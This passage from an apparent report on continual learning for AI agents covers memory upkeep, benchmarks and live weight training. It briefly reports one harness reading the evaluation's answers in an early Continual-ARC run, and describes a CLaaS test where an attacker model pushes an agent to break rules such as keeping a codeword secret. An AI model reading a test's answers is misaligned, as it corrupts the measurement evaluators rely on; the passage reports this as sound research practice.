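| Bets | Four steps | 6, 7, 22 or 40 | 41 | −7.0 points | −0.86 |
| Bets | A-Evolve | 7 or 22 | 22 | +0.8 points | −0.64 |
| Security | Four steps | 3 or 9 | 7 | −12.1 points | +0.33 |
| Security | A-Evolve | 3 | 4 | −15.0 points | −0.95 |
| All | | | 74 | −5.6 points | −0.53 |

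The frozen harnesses generally fell further behind as the tasks became less like those they had learned from. The correlation was −0.53, so the amount of shift accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in the gap.

A harness frozen earlier faces less familiar tasks, but it has also had less experience, which could explain the result instead. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared an early and a late frozen harness on the same ten batches of bets. The difference in experience was the same for every batch, but the earlier harness fell further behind on batches where its distance from the tasks exceeded the later harness's by more, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.88. This supports the view that shift itself makes old knowledge less useful.

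The result comes mainly from one method and one kind of task. Bets supplied 63 of the 74 comparisons and span only 17 days. Liu and colleagues recorded a single history of revisions for each method, so a second run could give different results. With A-Evolve, a single model edits the harness freely. It last changed the betting harness after batch 20, so the copy frozen after batch 22 should have been identical to the "updated" one, which helps explain why the average gap was close to zero. On the security challenges, the frozen harnesses did clearly worse, but the batches of 20 tasks were too small to measure shift reliably.

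The replay also can't separate the effect of repairing old rules from the effect of adding new ones, since the updated harness received both. Either effect would give the retailer a reason to keep revising. The added time is modest for bets but not trivial. The system spent about 23 hours on revision over the whole betting stream, and the agent took 42 seconds per bet, compared with 18 with the original harness.

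### Checking notes against the record

A reviser needs a way to tell wrong notes from right ones. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) describes a review between tasks, which the company calls dreaming. In the product version, a model reads the memory store and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new store, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn from*. The review doesn't change the model's weights, and it leaves the original store intact, so a bad review does no permanent damage.

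Anthropic demonstrated the method in the video game Pokémon Red, where the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that Claude used a building near the entrance as a landmark but wrongly noted that it stood on the eastern side. Each time Claude left the building, it therefore concluded that it had already crossed the mountain. It fell from the same one-way ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City on the far side.

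The researchers then had the model review the same folder of notes. It compared the notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps. The published accounts describe one run with each version of the note. This is convincing evidence that one wrong sentence can trap an agent, but it doesn't show how often a review would find such a mistake.

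A reviewer can correct a note that was wrong from the start, like the one about the landmark, by comparing it with the log. That comparison alone can't correct the retailer's 60-day note, because the note would match the logs from March. To find that mistake, the reviewer has to read the current policy page or recent sessions in which supervisors reversed the agent's refunds.

Anthropic also compared how two of its models took notes over about 10,000 steps of the game. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 created 413 files with almost a million characters and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Claude Fable 5 kept 10 files with about 43,000 characters and won four badges. Fable 5 left out what it could read on the screen, such as its money, and wrote down strategies and rules that it would otherwise have lost. Sonnet 3.7 wrote notes that soon went out of date, and once spent 17 steps creating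 and deleting files without making a move.

The comparison covers only one game per model, as Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*. Fable 5 is also a much newer and stronger model, so it might well have won more badges whatever notes it kept. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what a capable model chooses to write down than of how much tidy notes help. In another of Anthropic's experiments, the more advanced models did better when researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks and let them decide what to record.

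The largest experiment used about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 wrote and corrected a wiki over 128 sessions, and Anthropic tested the result with 25 questions. Answers based only on the wiki met 13% of the grading criteria at first and 48% after the wiki had grown, but searching the original documents alone reached 53%. Using the wiki and search together reached 61%, with about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone.

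The accounts describe only one such wiki, and a gain of eight points on 25 questions could easily be smaller or larger on another set. РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина*, a Ukrainian news report, also describes a knowledge base about company mergers that raised accuracy from 73% with ordinary search to 87%. But the wiki brought no clear benefit on a task where a single document usually held the answer, according to PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary. A wiki seems most useful for questions that draw on many documents. The retailer's agent usually needs one policy page and one order record, so it would probably gain little.

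### Choosing maintenance rules

The retailer can combine several ways of keeping its store correct, each of which catches different faults.

| Rule | Example at the retailer | What it helps with | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a date and source on each note | "Return window, from the policy page, 10 March" | Tracing a doubtful rule | Nobody compares the note with the current page |
| Set an expiry date | The 60-day rule ends on 30 May | Facts with a known end | Most changes come without notice |
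| Let a newer note replace an older one | The 30-day note replaces the 60-day note | Conflicting rules | The newer note may be the wrong one |
| Retest | Run the refund skill with the new tool | Procedures that no longer work | Someone has to know the right result |
| Delete | Remove a skill for a tool that no longer exists | Clutter and bad advice | The agent may need the note again |
| Keep the full record | Save the conversation and tool calls | Repairing a badly written note | Old records confirm old rules |

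The expiry date in the table follows from the policy. A customer who bought something on 31 March, the last day of the old rules, can return it until 30 May. After that, a note about the 60-day rule can only mislead the agent. A note about the surge of returns in January stops being useful in February but becomes useful again the next January, so the retailer should archive it, much as Widmer and Kubat's learners kept old descriptions for when earlier conditions returned.

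Replacement is easy to automate if every note has a topic label. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works*, the documentation of a commercial memory service, describes this approach. In search results, a new fact replaces an older one with the same label, but the service keeps the old version and the original messages. If the agent files the old and new notes under different labels, such as "return window" and "late refunds", both remain active. Replacement alone is also not enough for the retailer's change, because through April and May the correct rule depended on the purchase date.

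Of these rules, deletion and record-keeping have the most direct support, which comes from Zhang and colleagues' restricted updates. The case for dates and sources is mostly practical. Thomas recommends including them and separating confirmed decisions from guesses, since the next reader can mistake a guess for a fact. Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents* reports that Anthropic's platform for agents logs every change to a memory, so a developer can see where a note came from, delete it or restore an earlier version.

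Rechecking every note every day would be too much work for any company. According to Qubit, Anthropic's researchers suggest that the agent most often check notes that go out of date easily or that it uses a lot. They also advise taking particular care with the few notes that the harness inserts at the start of every task, because an error in them affects all later work.

A rough calculation shows how often to check. Suppose a check costs $K$, the agent uses the note $n$ times a month, each use of a wrong note costs $l$, and the chance that the fact changes in a given month is $\lambda$. If someone checks every $T$ months, a change will on average go unnoticed for half that time. The monthly cost is then about

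$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{\lambda\, n\, l\, T}{2},$$

which is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\lambda\, n\, l}}.$$

When a check costs \$3, each wrong use loses \$6 and the chance of change is 10% a month, the retailer should check a note about once a week if the agent uses it 200 times a month. If the agent uses the note twice a month, a check about every ten weeks is enough.

The retailer doesn't have to wait for the next check when it makes a change itself. If each note and skill is labeled with the tool or policy it depends on, the engineer who replaces the refund tool in May can find the ones that depend on it and retest them before the new tool goes live.

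## How to test whether an agent has learned

By September the retailer's agent resolves 84% of requests, up from 76% in June, and its memory store holds several hundred notes. The notes may not have caused the improvement. If returns have fallen from 45% to 20% of requests and tracking now makes up half, the change in task mix alone would raise success to almost 84%. A new version of the model or a clearer policy page could also have caused the rise.

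A high score doesn't show that an agent has learned, because it may only reflect a strong model. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same kind of notepad and tested each model with and without it. GPT-5.4 ended with the higher score, 8.0% against 3.5% on a normalised scale, though that difference could be chance. But Sonnet 4.6 gained more from its earlier experience, achieving 18.2% of its possible improvement against 7.8% for GPT-5.4.

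### The same tasks with and without memory

To isolate the effect of learning, the retailer can run the agent twice on the same task stream, once letting it keep its notes and once having the harness wipe its memory before each task. Theekond run is called the reset baseline. The model, instructions, tools and feedback stay the same, so a strong model or an easy task helps both runs equally. ContinualSkillBench used this comparison to study skills.

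If an identical request comes back, the agent can succeed by copying its old answer, as it could in the bank experiment. A better test repeats the same kind of task with new details, such as another bundled return with different orders and amounts. Success on these tasks shows that the agent remembered something useful. After the stream, the tester freezes the agent's memory and gives it held-out tasks, which are of kinds it did not see during the stream, to test whether it also became better at new work.

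Recovering from an error within one task is not learning either, so *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts successful retries separately from improvement on later tasks. It also adds a third run, called Frozen, in which the agent keeps its files and earlier state but can't make new learning updates between tasks.

The third run matters when later work depends on earlier work. In one of Chen and colleagues' streams, the agent cleans a set of data in one task and uses it to make a forecast in a later one. A reset agent no longer has the cleaned data, so it fails even if it can forecast well. The difference between the Frozen and Reset runs measures the effect of keeping files and state, and the difference between the learning run and the Frozen run measures the effect of the updates. Chen and colleagues found that updates did not necessarily improve later work. They treat these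 differences as descriptive because some of the agents they tested had no learning procedure and some runs used different software versions.

A stream also has to contain something to learn. Asawa and colleagues require tasks that leave room for improvement and share a hidden structure that the agent can discover. They argue that stringing together tasks from existing benchmarks doesn't meet this requirement, because those tasks are usually unrelated. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) takes a simpler approach, using existing tasks that share one environment, such as 22 bug reports about the same software library or 44 faulty queries to the same database. The retailer's requests all concern one shop, so they share plenty of structure, but tracking requests would still make a poor test because the agent already gets 95% of them right.

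### How Continual-ARC charges for help

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) is the most complete version of this test and uses the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. A program generates new grids for each hidden rule, so an agent can attempt the same task many times without seeing the same puzzle twice.

The stream has 25 tasks and 200 puzzles, eight for each task. About four tasks are active at a time. A task usually appears for a few puzzles, disappears for around thirty, and then returns. New tasks arrive throughout the first half of the stream. The agent sees a label that identifies the task, so it can tell when an old one has come back. A retailer's agent has a harder job because customers don't label their requests.

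On each puzzle the agent can submit an answer or ask for a demonstration, which is another solved example of the rule. Each wrong answer or demonstration uses one point of a 16-point budget, with at most eight of each. If the agent never solves the puzzle, it is scored as having used all 16 points. An agent that asks for three demonstrations, submits one wrong answer and then succeeds uses four points, or 25% of the budget. At the retailer, a demonstration would be like asking a supervisor to work through a similar refund.

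The share of the budget an agent uses can show learning that its success rate misses. GLM-5.3 Flash, the stronger of the two main models in the study, solved nearly every puzzle with or without notes. After it had seen every task, it used 13.6% of the budget per solved puzzle with notes and 17.5% without them.

Let $U$ be the average share of the budget that the learning agent spends over the stream, and $U_0$ the share that the reset baseline spends. Let $U^*$ be what the same system would spend with perfect memory, paying the baseline's price the first time it meets a task and nothing on any return. The share learned is

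$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^*}.$$

Suppose each task comes up three times and the reset agent uses 60% of the budget every time. Then $U_0$ is 60, and $U^*$ is 20 because an agent with perfect memory would use 60% on the first visit and nothing on the other two. If the learning agent uses 45% on average, $L = 15/40 = 0.375$, so it has achieved a little over a third of the reduction that memory could bring. A negative $L$ means the notes did harm.

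After the stream come two tests of 100 puzzles each. The seen test uses fresh puzzles from the 25 familiar tasks, and the held-out test uses 100 new tasks. Here the best possible spending is zero, so Lenton and colleagues divide the saving by everything the baseline spent:

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}.$$

If spending on a test were again 60 and 45, $S$ would be 0.25. $L$ and $S$ have different denominators, so an $L$ of 0.375 and an $S$ of 0.25 can describe the same saving.

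### What the agents saved

The table gives $S$, with 95% intervals in brackets where the study reports them clearly. The smaller model is Qwen3.5-9B. Both models ran in prime-agent, an off-the-shelf harness, except in the rows for the demonstration cache and the program library.

| What carried over between puzzles | Qwen, seen tasks | GLM, seen tasks | Qwen, held-out tasks | GLM, held-out tasks |
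|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, harness as shipped | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) |
| Notes, with expert guidance | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.13) | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.84) | About 0 | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.16) |
| A cache of demonstrations | 0.37 (0.26 to 0.51) | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.57) | −0.01 | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.06) |
| A library of programs | 0.65 (0.46 to 0.86) | 0.81 (0.59 to 1.00) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.14) |
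| Trained weights | 0.57 (0.48 to 0.67) | Not tested | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.35) | Not tested |

The cache of demonstrations is a deliberately crude baseline. It stores the solved examples the agent has paid for and shows them again for free when the task returns. It draws no lessons from them, yet it saved more than the notes either model kept in the harness as shipped. A memory product that can't beat such a cache adds little, and the retailer could include one in its own test at almost no cost.

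GLM's 0.25 is an average over three runs. The study's main table lists 0.12 for the same set-up, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.27. If the 0.12 came from one of those runs, the other two averaged about 0.32, so someone who ran the test only once could have found either a clear benefit or none.

The expert guidance was to write a program for each task, check it against the demonstrations, then store and reuse it. With this guidance GLM saved 0.74 on seen tasks, so the harness could store and reuse useful knowledge, but a person had worked out what was worth storing. Qwen could not follow the procedure well enough to benefit, though it saved 0.34 when GLM wrote the notes and both models had the guidance.

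On held-out tasks, no form of notes produced a measurable saving. The puzzles' rules come from generators that share a library of 160 basic operations, so an agent could have noted these operations and reused them on new tasks. Training Qwen's weights to imitate GLM helped on new tasks, with a saving of 0.29. Part of that saving came from learning to use the harness, which had been a handicap. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 held-out tasks in the prime-agent harness and 31 in a plain loop with no coding tools. After training it solved 47 to 52, more than in either setup before, so it had also become better at the puzzles.

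### Notes that never reached the agent

Lenton and colleagues read the stored files to find out why the notes helped so little. GLM had written down a rule for every task. But the harness showed GLM only six notes per puzzle and chose them before the upcoming task was known, so GLM received the relevant rule on only 40 of 154 returns. In the retrieval formula given earlier, $r$ was about 0.26, so better notes would have made little difference.

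Another model, GPT-6 Luna, was tested in three harnesses, and the fault was different in each. In prime-agent, a note survived to the next session only if the model marked it as global, and the model never did. The hermes-agent harness loaded its stored skills every time, but they contained general advice that didn't reduce spending. The openclaw harness never moved anything into its long-term memory. Asking the agent to write to memory freely after every puzzle produced a clear gain only in prime-agent, where the saving on seen tasks reached 0.42. With expert guidance, the saving was between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three harnesses.

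A tester should therefore save what the agent stored and what it retrieved, as well as its scores. Otherwise the retailer might conclude that notes don't work when the problem is the search that retrieves them.

These results have several limits. Most of the runs used fairly small models on the easiest of the benchmark's three sets of puzzles, and stronger models may judge better what to keep. Grid puzzles need no professional knowledge, which makes for a clean test but leaves out most of what a retailer's agent has to learn. Every system ran on the same fixed stream of tasks, so the intervals reflect variation between tasks but not between streams. Some of prime-agent's skills, including one for refining what it had stored, failed to load, which may have made that harness look worse than it is. The lead author's employer builds agent systems, but none of the three tested here.

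In an early run of the experiment, one harness gained access to the evaluation itself. An agent that can read the answers will appear to learn very fast, so the researchers now confine each harness and advise other testers to do the same.

### Why memory helps more in CL-Bench

Anthropic reports a much larger benefit from memory. On CL-Bench, the benchmark from *Continual Learning Bench*, its Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without. CL-Bench measures improvement as

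$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{reset}}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible. If Anthropic's scores are plain averages on a scale that ends at 1, memory closed $0.183/0.345$, or 53%, of the gap. When Asawa and colleagues published the benchmark in June 2026, the best system gained 25.4%.

These results don't contradict the near-zero savings in Continual-ARC, because the tests differ in three ways, including the model used. Opus 5.5 is far stronger than Qwen3.5-9B, and in Continual-ARC the stronger model was the one that learned from guidance.

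CL-Bench and Continual-ARC differ in how much of what an agent learns on one task helps with the others. In CL-Bench, each task stream stays in a single environment whose quirks recur. In one stream, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has cryptic table names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. It earns a higher reward when it makes fewer exploratory queries. Almost everything it learns about the database on the third question helps on the tenth. In Continual-ARC, a rule learned on one task is useless for the other 24, and the agent has to find the right note after a long gap.

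A gain in CL-Bench is most like a saving on seen tasks, because the later questions concern the same database, opponent or market as the earlier ones. GLM's 0.74 with guidance shows that notes can help a great deal with familiar work. Anthropic's scores are not evidence that Opus 5.5's notes on one company's database would help it with another's.

CL-Bench also tests what happens when the environment changes. Halfway through the database questions, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of the agent's knowledge becomes wrong. Asawa and colleagues measure the gain on the first question after each change separately from the gain on later questions. The first question shows whether old knowledge carries over, and the later ones show how quickly the agent adapts. GPT-5.4 with its whole history in context gained almost nothing on the first questions after a change. The retailer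 could also measure results on the first few returns after a policy change separately, because its monthly average would hide them.

### Harder work, but no reset baseline

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on assignments that are much closer to office work than grid puzzles are. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 series of assignments, which cover 89 roles. Each series has five levels that build on one another, and the agent has to pass each level to reach the next. In one series, an engineer's agent lists the bug fixes that an old computer chip design lacks, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, patch the design, check its security and write a notice to customers.

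The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, completed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one attempt at each, and 47.7% when it received feedback after a failure and had one chance to revise. The benchmark's creators point out that this comparison measures feedback and revision together, and that only a matched run with the memory reset before each series would show what the agent gained from retained knowledge. The scores measure how well these agents do professional work, but they don't isolate learning.

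A change in pass rate from one level to the next is not clear evidence of learning. Of the levels it reached, Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels, 66% of second, 69% of third, 85% of fourth and 70% of fifth. Only 47 series got as far as the fourth level, and they were probably the easier ones, which could explain the rise to 85%. Later levels also have more requirements, which makes them harder to pass.

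Grading adds further uncertainty. A language model checks each submission against about 27 requirements on average, and the submission must meet all of them to pass. The model's verdicts matched those of human graders on 96.9% of individual requirements. If errors were independent and equally likely on every requirement, the model would match human graders on all 27 about 42% of the time. The true figure should be higher because errors probably cluster on a few difficult requirements, but a small error rate per requirement can still distort a score that depends on all of them.

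### When the order of tasks changes the result

The score of an agent with memory also depends on which tasks it has already done. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave four learning agents the same 50 tasks in two different orders. One agent fell from first place to last when the order changed. The trial was small, with three runs per order, so some of the change in ranking may have been luck.

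The main experiment controlled which tasks the agent learned from before each test. The researchers gave the agent one task, the probe, repeatedly, with 6 to 12 other tasks in between. The agent learned only from those other tasks. In one version most of them helped with the probe, and in the other most interfered with it. To determine which tasks helped or interfered, the researchers showed three models one task as a worked example and recorded whether it raised or lowered their scores on another. Eight agents, all using the same model, then worked through 50 streams of programming tasks and 50 of tool-use tasks in each version, with five runs of each stream.

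Let $p_w$ be the agent's score on the probe after a short warm-up, and $p_i$ its score on each of $m$ later appearances. The study defines forgetting as

$$F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \max(0,\; p_w - p_i),$$

and it defines backward transfer, the average improvement, in the same way with the sign reversed. Both formulas treat ordinary fluctuation as a real change. If an agent scores 60% after the warm-up and then 70%, 50%, 65% and 55%, its average hasn't moved, yet it shows 3.75 points of forgetting and 3.75 points of improvement.

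Subtracting one from the other gives the net change, which still depends on the agent's earlier tasks. On programming tasks, a simple agent that retrieves old transcripts lost a net 5.3 points after mostly helpful histories and 14.9 after mostly interfering ones. HippoRAG-v2, whose retrieval system is more elaborate, gained 5.0 points in the first case and lost 10.2 in the second. In a separate trial with shorter histories, recent tasks tended to have the most influence. When five helpful tasks followed five interfering ones, seven of the eight agents recovered.

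Task order also affects which kind of memory works best. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang et al., 2026) took 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks and presented them in three ways. The agent either kept a separate memory for each benchmark, worked through the benchmarks one after another with a single memory, or worked through all 300 tasks shuffled together. The agents were not shown the correct answers and had to learn from their own feedback. The table gives the change relative to an agent without memory, averaged over five methods and three models.

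| Presentation | Average gain | Results above the no-memory score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate memories | +1.37 points | 34 of 45 |
| One benchmark after another | +0.75 points | 28 of 45 |
| Shuffled together | +0.90 points | 28 of 45 |

The averages combine methods that performed differently. ACE, which puts its accumulated strategies into the agent's instructions, gained 2.28 points with separate memories but lost 1.26 when the tasks were shuffled. A-Mem, which retrieves selected notes for each task, gained about 2 points in both cases. A single file of advice could be enough for a retailer whose agent handles only returns, but an agent that switches between returns, deliveries and invoices would probably do better with retrieval.

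These differences are small, and the baseline may not be precise enough to support them. The scores without memory are reported without a margin of error and appear to come from single runs. For GPT-5.4, the average score from one such run could have a standard error of up to about 2.6 points from chance alone. If the baseline scored low by chance, all five methods would look better than they are. Every one-after-another run also used the same order for the six benchmarks, so a different order might have changed the results in that row.

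A tester can order tasks to reveal particular faults. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) uses three short streams of tasks. The first repeats one kind of task to test whether the agent accumulates knowledge. The second follows two familiar tasks with three unrelated ones to test whether the agent retains that knowledge. The third changes a rule after three tasks. The retailer could copy the third stream using returns from before and after it introduced its 30-day limit. An agent that does well on the first stream and badly on the third has learned the old policy too firmly.

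### How many runs, and at what cost

One run with memory is a single observation, however many tasks it contains, because a bad note written on the fifth task can affect the next hundred. In AgentStream, GPT-5.4 with A-Mem averaged 50% on a set of customer-service tasks, the same as its score without memory. But the standard deviation over three shuffles of the tasks was 36 points, so a company that tried only one order could have found a large gain or a large loss.

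Suppose the retailer runs its stream of requests in five different orders, each with and without memory, and the gains from memory are 12, 3, −2, 9 and 8 points. The average gain is 6 points, but with so few runs the 95% interval is about −1 to 13, so the retailer can't rule out that the notes do nothing. If the stream has 100 requests and each attempt costs \$0.50, the test takes 1,000 attempts and costs \$500. Testing ten orders instead of five would cost another \$500, which is little compared with the cost of a year of using a memory system that doesn't help.

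The memory system can also be expensive. Asawa and colleagues compared several systems on CL-Bench, all using GPT-5.4. The costs are averages for a full run of one task stream.

| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Gain over reset baseline | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | \$18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% ± 5.9 | \$18.30 |
| Codex, with a single continuing conversation | 14.6% | \$27.20 |
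| ACE, a playbook updated after each question | 8.6% ± 2.5 | \$62.80 |
| A notepad that the model edits | 7.8% ± 3.0 | \$14.30 |

The most expensive system gained less than half as much as simply keeping the history. Keeping the history may lose this advantage in longer streams, since the streams tested here contain only tens of problems. Time can matter as much as money. In the *Continual Learning Exam*, the cheap model Hy3 completed 27.3% of levels for \$16 but took 80 hours, while GPT-5.6-Terra completed 33.2% in 20 hours for \$83.

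A company with enough customers can also test on live work. It could assign each customer at random to an agent that keeps notes or to one that starts fresh each time, and compare the two groups over the same weeks. Seasonal changes and new products would then affect both groups equally. If the notes help, customers whose agent starts fresh will get worse service, so the company might keep that group small.

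Customer testimonials for memory products rarely describe how the test was designed. A company may truthfully say that its agent's errors fell by half after it turned on memory, but readers can't tell whether the company also changed the model that month, counted repeats of the same request, or started using memory after an unusually bad week. A useful account would give the number and kinds of tasks, the same agent's score with its memory reset, and the spread in scores between runs.

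An advertisement that features one customer's results can mislead even when every customer measures honestly. If twenty companies adopt a product that has no effect, and chance moves each one's success rate up or down with a standard deviation of ten points, the luckiest company will on average see a rise of about 19 points, and it is the one most likely to appear in the advertisement.

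## When to update the model's weights instead

Suppose such a test shows that notes help the retailer's agent with familiar requests but not with new kinds. In Continual-ARC, likewise, only training the weights saved effort on new puzzles. The retailer could improve the notes, wait for a better model, or change the weights of the model it has. Researchers disagree about how often changing the weights will be necessary.

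### The dispute over notes

In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel presented the case for leaving weights alone, before arguing against it, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The argument is that models are quickly getting better at using what they read. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so training's need for vast amounts of data matters little if the finished model learns quickly within a session. New employees often need six months to become useful. If those six months fitted into a context window, a model could learn the job without changing its weights.

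Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had defended much of it in an interview with Patel that February. He compared learning in context to human learning on the job, but called it "a little weaker and a little short term". His best example is programming, where an engineer may take six months to understand a company's code, while Claude reads the code into its context and starts work. Amodei said users seldom complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at the company. He was not certain that this kind of learning would be enough for every job, and Anthropic was also working on models that keep learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI is more confident. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him saying that "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from human learning.

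Patel replied that programming is unusual, because a codebase already records much of what an engineer needs to know. Amodei answered that this supports his point, because reading the codebase had replaced months of learning. Their disagreement is therefore partly about how much of the knowledge needed for other jobs is written down, or could be. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel imagines a student who tries to play the saxophone, writes notes and leaves. The next student reads the notes before trying, and so on. He argues that no student will play well at the first attempt, however many came before.

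Patel also argues that agents can learn some kinds of work only by doing them. A developer can have a thousand copies of an agent attempt the same programming task, but nobody can rerun a court case or an election a thousand times. Similarly, people discover what mistakes an agent makes at a particular company only when it is used there. Patel says that a laboratory uses 30 to 50% of its computing power to serve users, and that almost none of this work improves the model. He also thinks that an ever-growing context can't hold all this experience, and that compressing it into weights helps a model generalize.

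The saxophone argument is strong for abilities a model lacks. But the retailer's agent can already read a policy and add up refunds, so it needs to be told about bundled returns, not to practise them. The argument about data shows that discarding experience is wasteful, but notes also preserve it, and a developer can train the next model on old transcripts.

Relying on longer contexts has problems too. Context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*. But if a conversation takes 5,000 tokens, a million-token context holds only 200 conversations, or one month of the retailer's bundled returns. Amodei also acknowledged that quality may fall when a model uses contexts longer than those it trained on. A frozen model can save space by writing notes for itself, as a commenter points out in the forum discussion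 *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, but its performance then depends on how good the notes are.

### Context and weights on the same tasks

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* compared the two approaches on 109 tasks in four environments. Its agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded 28.8% of the time with no memory. Putting records of its earlier attempts in context raised this to 49.4% under the best rule for choosing records, and adding weight training raised it to 51.6%. Weight training alone helped less than the records alone.

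The training method, GRPO, has the agent make several attempts at the same task, 16 in this study. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$ and the average reward is $\bar r$, the attempt gets the credit

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

Training makes the model more likely to repeat actions from attempts with positive credit. If four of 16 attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each success has a credit of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 get 0, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing. The retailer would need its simulated order system to train this way. To train on live refunds, it would need a method that learns from single attempts.

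With old attempts in context, the agent looked up fewer facts but often didn't inspect the current task or check its result. Adding GRPO training restored some of this checking but not the extra lookups. The average gain of 2.2 points for one small model is modest, but it suggests that context is a good place for facts and that training can improve habits such as checking.

### Training on live work

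Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, describe a system that updates an agent's weights while it works. CLaaS stands for continual learning as a service, and it works as follows:

1. The agent handles a task and a program scores the result. The system stores the conversation and score in a buffer of up to 512 examples.
2. Once the buffer has 32 examples, a separate process draws 32 at random and computes a weight update.
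3. The system loads the new weights into the running agent.
4. Each example stays available for a set number of updates, and then the system deletes it.

The updates leave the original weights unchanged. In place of a weight matrix $W$, the system uses $W + BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices, and trains only $A$ and $B$. This addition is called a LoRA adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 32, the size Fallah and colleagues used, $A$ and $B$ together contain about 1.6% as many numbers as $W$.

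The buffer lets the system learn several times from a task that happens only once. With the REINFORCE++ training algorithm, the final success rate was 31.2% when examples expired after one update and 43.9% when they lasted for 25. When they lasted for 50, training collapsed because the model had changed too much since producing the old examples.

The best algorithm was self-distillation. A slowly updated copy of the model sees the request $x$ together with feedback $f$ on the agent's attempt. Training then reduces the difference

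$$D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\; \pi_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid x, f)\big)$$

between the agent's next-token probabilities without the feedback and the copy's probabilities with it. In this way the agent learns to act as if it had already read the correction.

The test had 100 scenarios in which an agent based on Qwen3-8B had to follow several rules, such as keeping a codeword secret, while another model tried to make it break them. The attacker had up to three tries per scenario and learned from each. The agent worked through the scenarios in five groups of 20.

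| How the agent learned | Success on groups it had not yet reached | Points lost on earlier groups | Final success on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | | | 27.2% |
| Past feedback in context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| Weights, PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Weights, REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| Weights, self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The first column of results is the best evidence of learning, because by the end the agent had trained on every group. Even in that column, self-distillation had more than twice the success rate of feedback in context.

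*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* found the opposite, probably because the tasks differed. Bug reports about one software library share facts that an agent can look up in its old attempts. In the CLaaS test, each scenario had a new combination of rules, so old feedback contained few useful facts and the agent needed a general habit of following its instructions under pressure. The version with context also had a weak memory. It held up to 20,000 tokens of raw feedback, including the attackers' messages, and distilled lessons might have worked better.

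The result covers one small model and one kind of task, where a program could grade every reply. A reply passed if it broke none of the rules, so an agent might still score well after becoming too cautious to help customers. The points lost on earlier groups also don't show whether the model became worse at unrelated work.

### Training in the middle of a task

Agents often go wrong late in a long task, when they revisit places they have searched or repeat an action that has failed. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, try to prevent this by training the model during the task. Every five steps, their system trains an adapter to predict some recent text, which can be the agent's latest reasoning and action, the environment's latest response, or a summary of progress so far. The agent then continues with the updated adapter. The method needs no grades or correct answers.

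The danger is that a stuck agent trains on its own repetition. If it keeps writing that it will open the same drawer, each update makes that action more likely. Wang and colleagues therefore give token $j$ in the training text the weight

$$w_j = \max\!\left(0.05,\; \frac{1}{1+f_j}\right),$$

where $f_j$ is the largest number of times that any three-token sequence containing it appeared in earlier updates. A token in a sequence that has appeared three times counts a quarter as much as a new one. The agent can still learn that it found a key, even if the rest of the sentence is old.

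On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 50.7% to 55.7%, compared with 53.1% for training without the reweighting. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repairs, the larger Qwen3.5-27B improved from 57.8% to 62.7%. These gains, averaged over three runs, are the largest reported, and the best kind of training text differed between models, so a new user should expect smaller gains.

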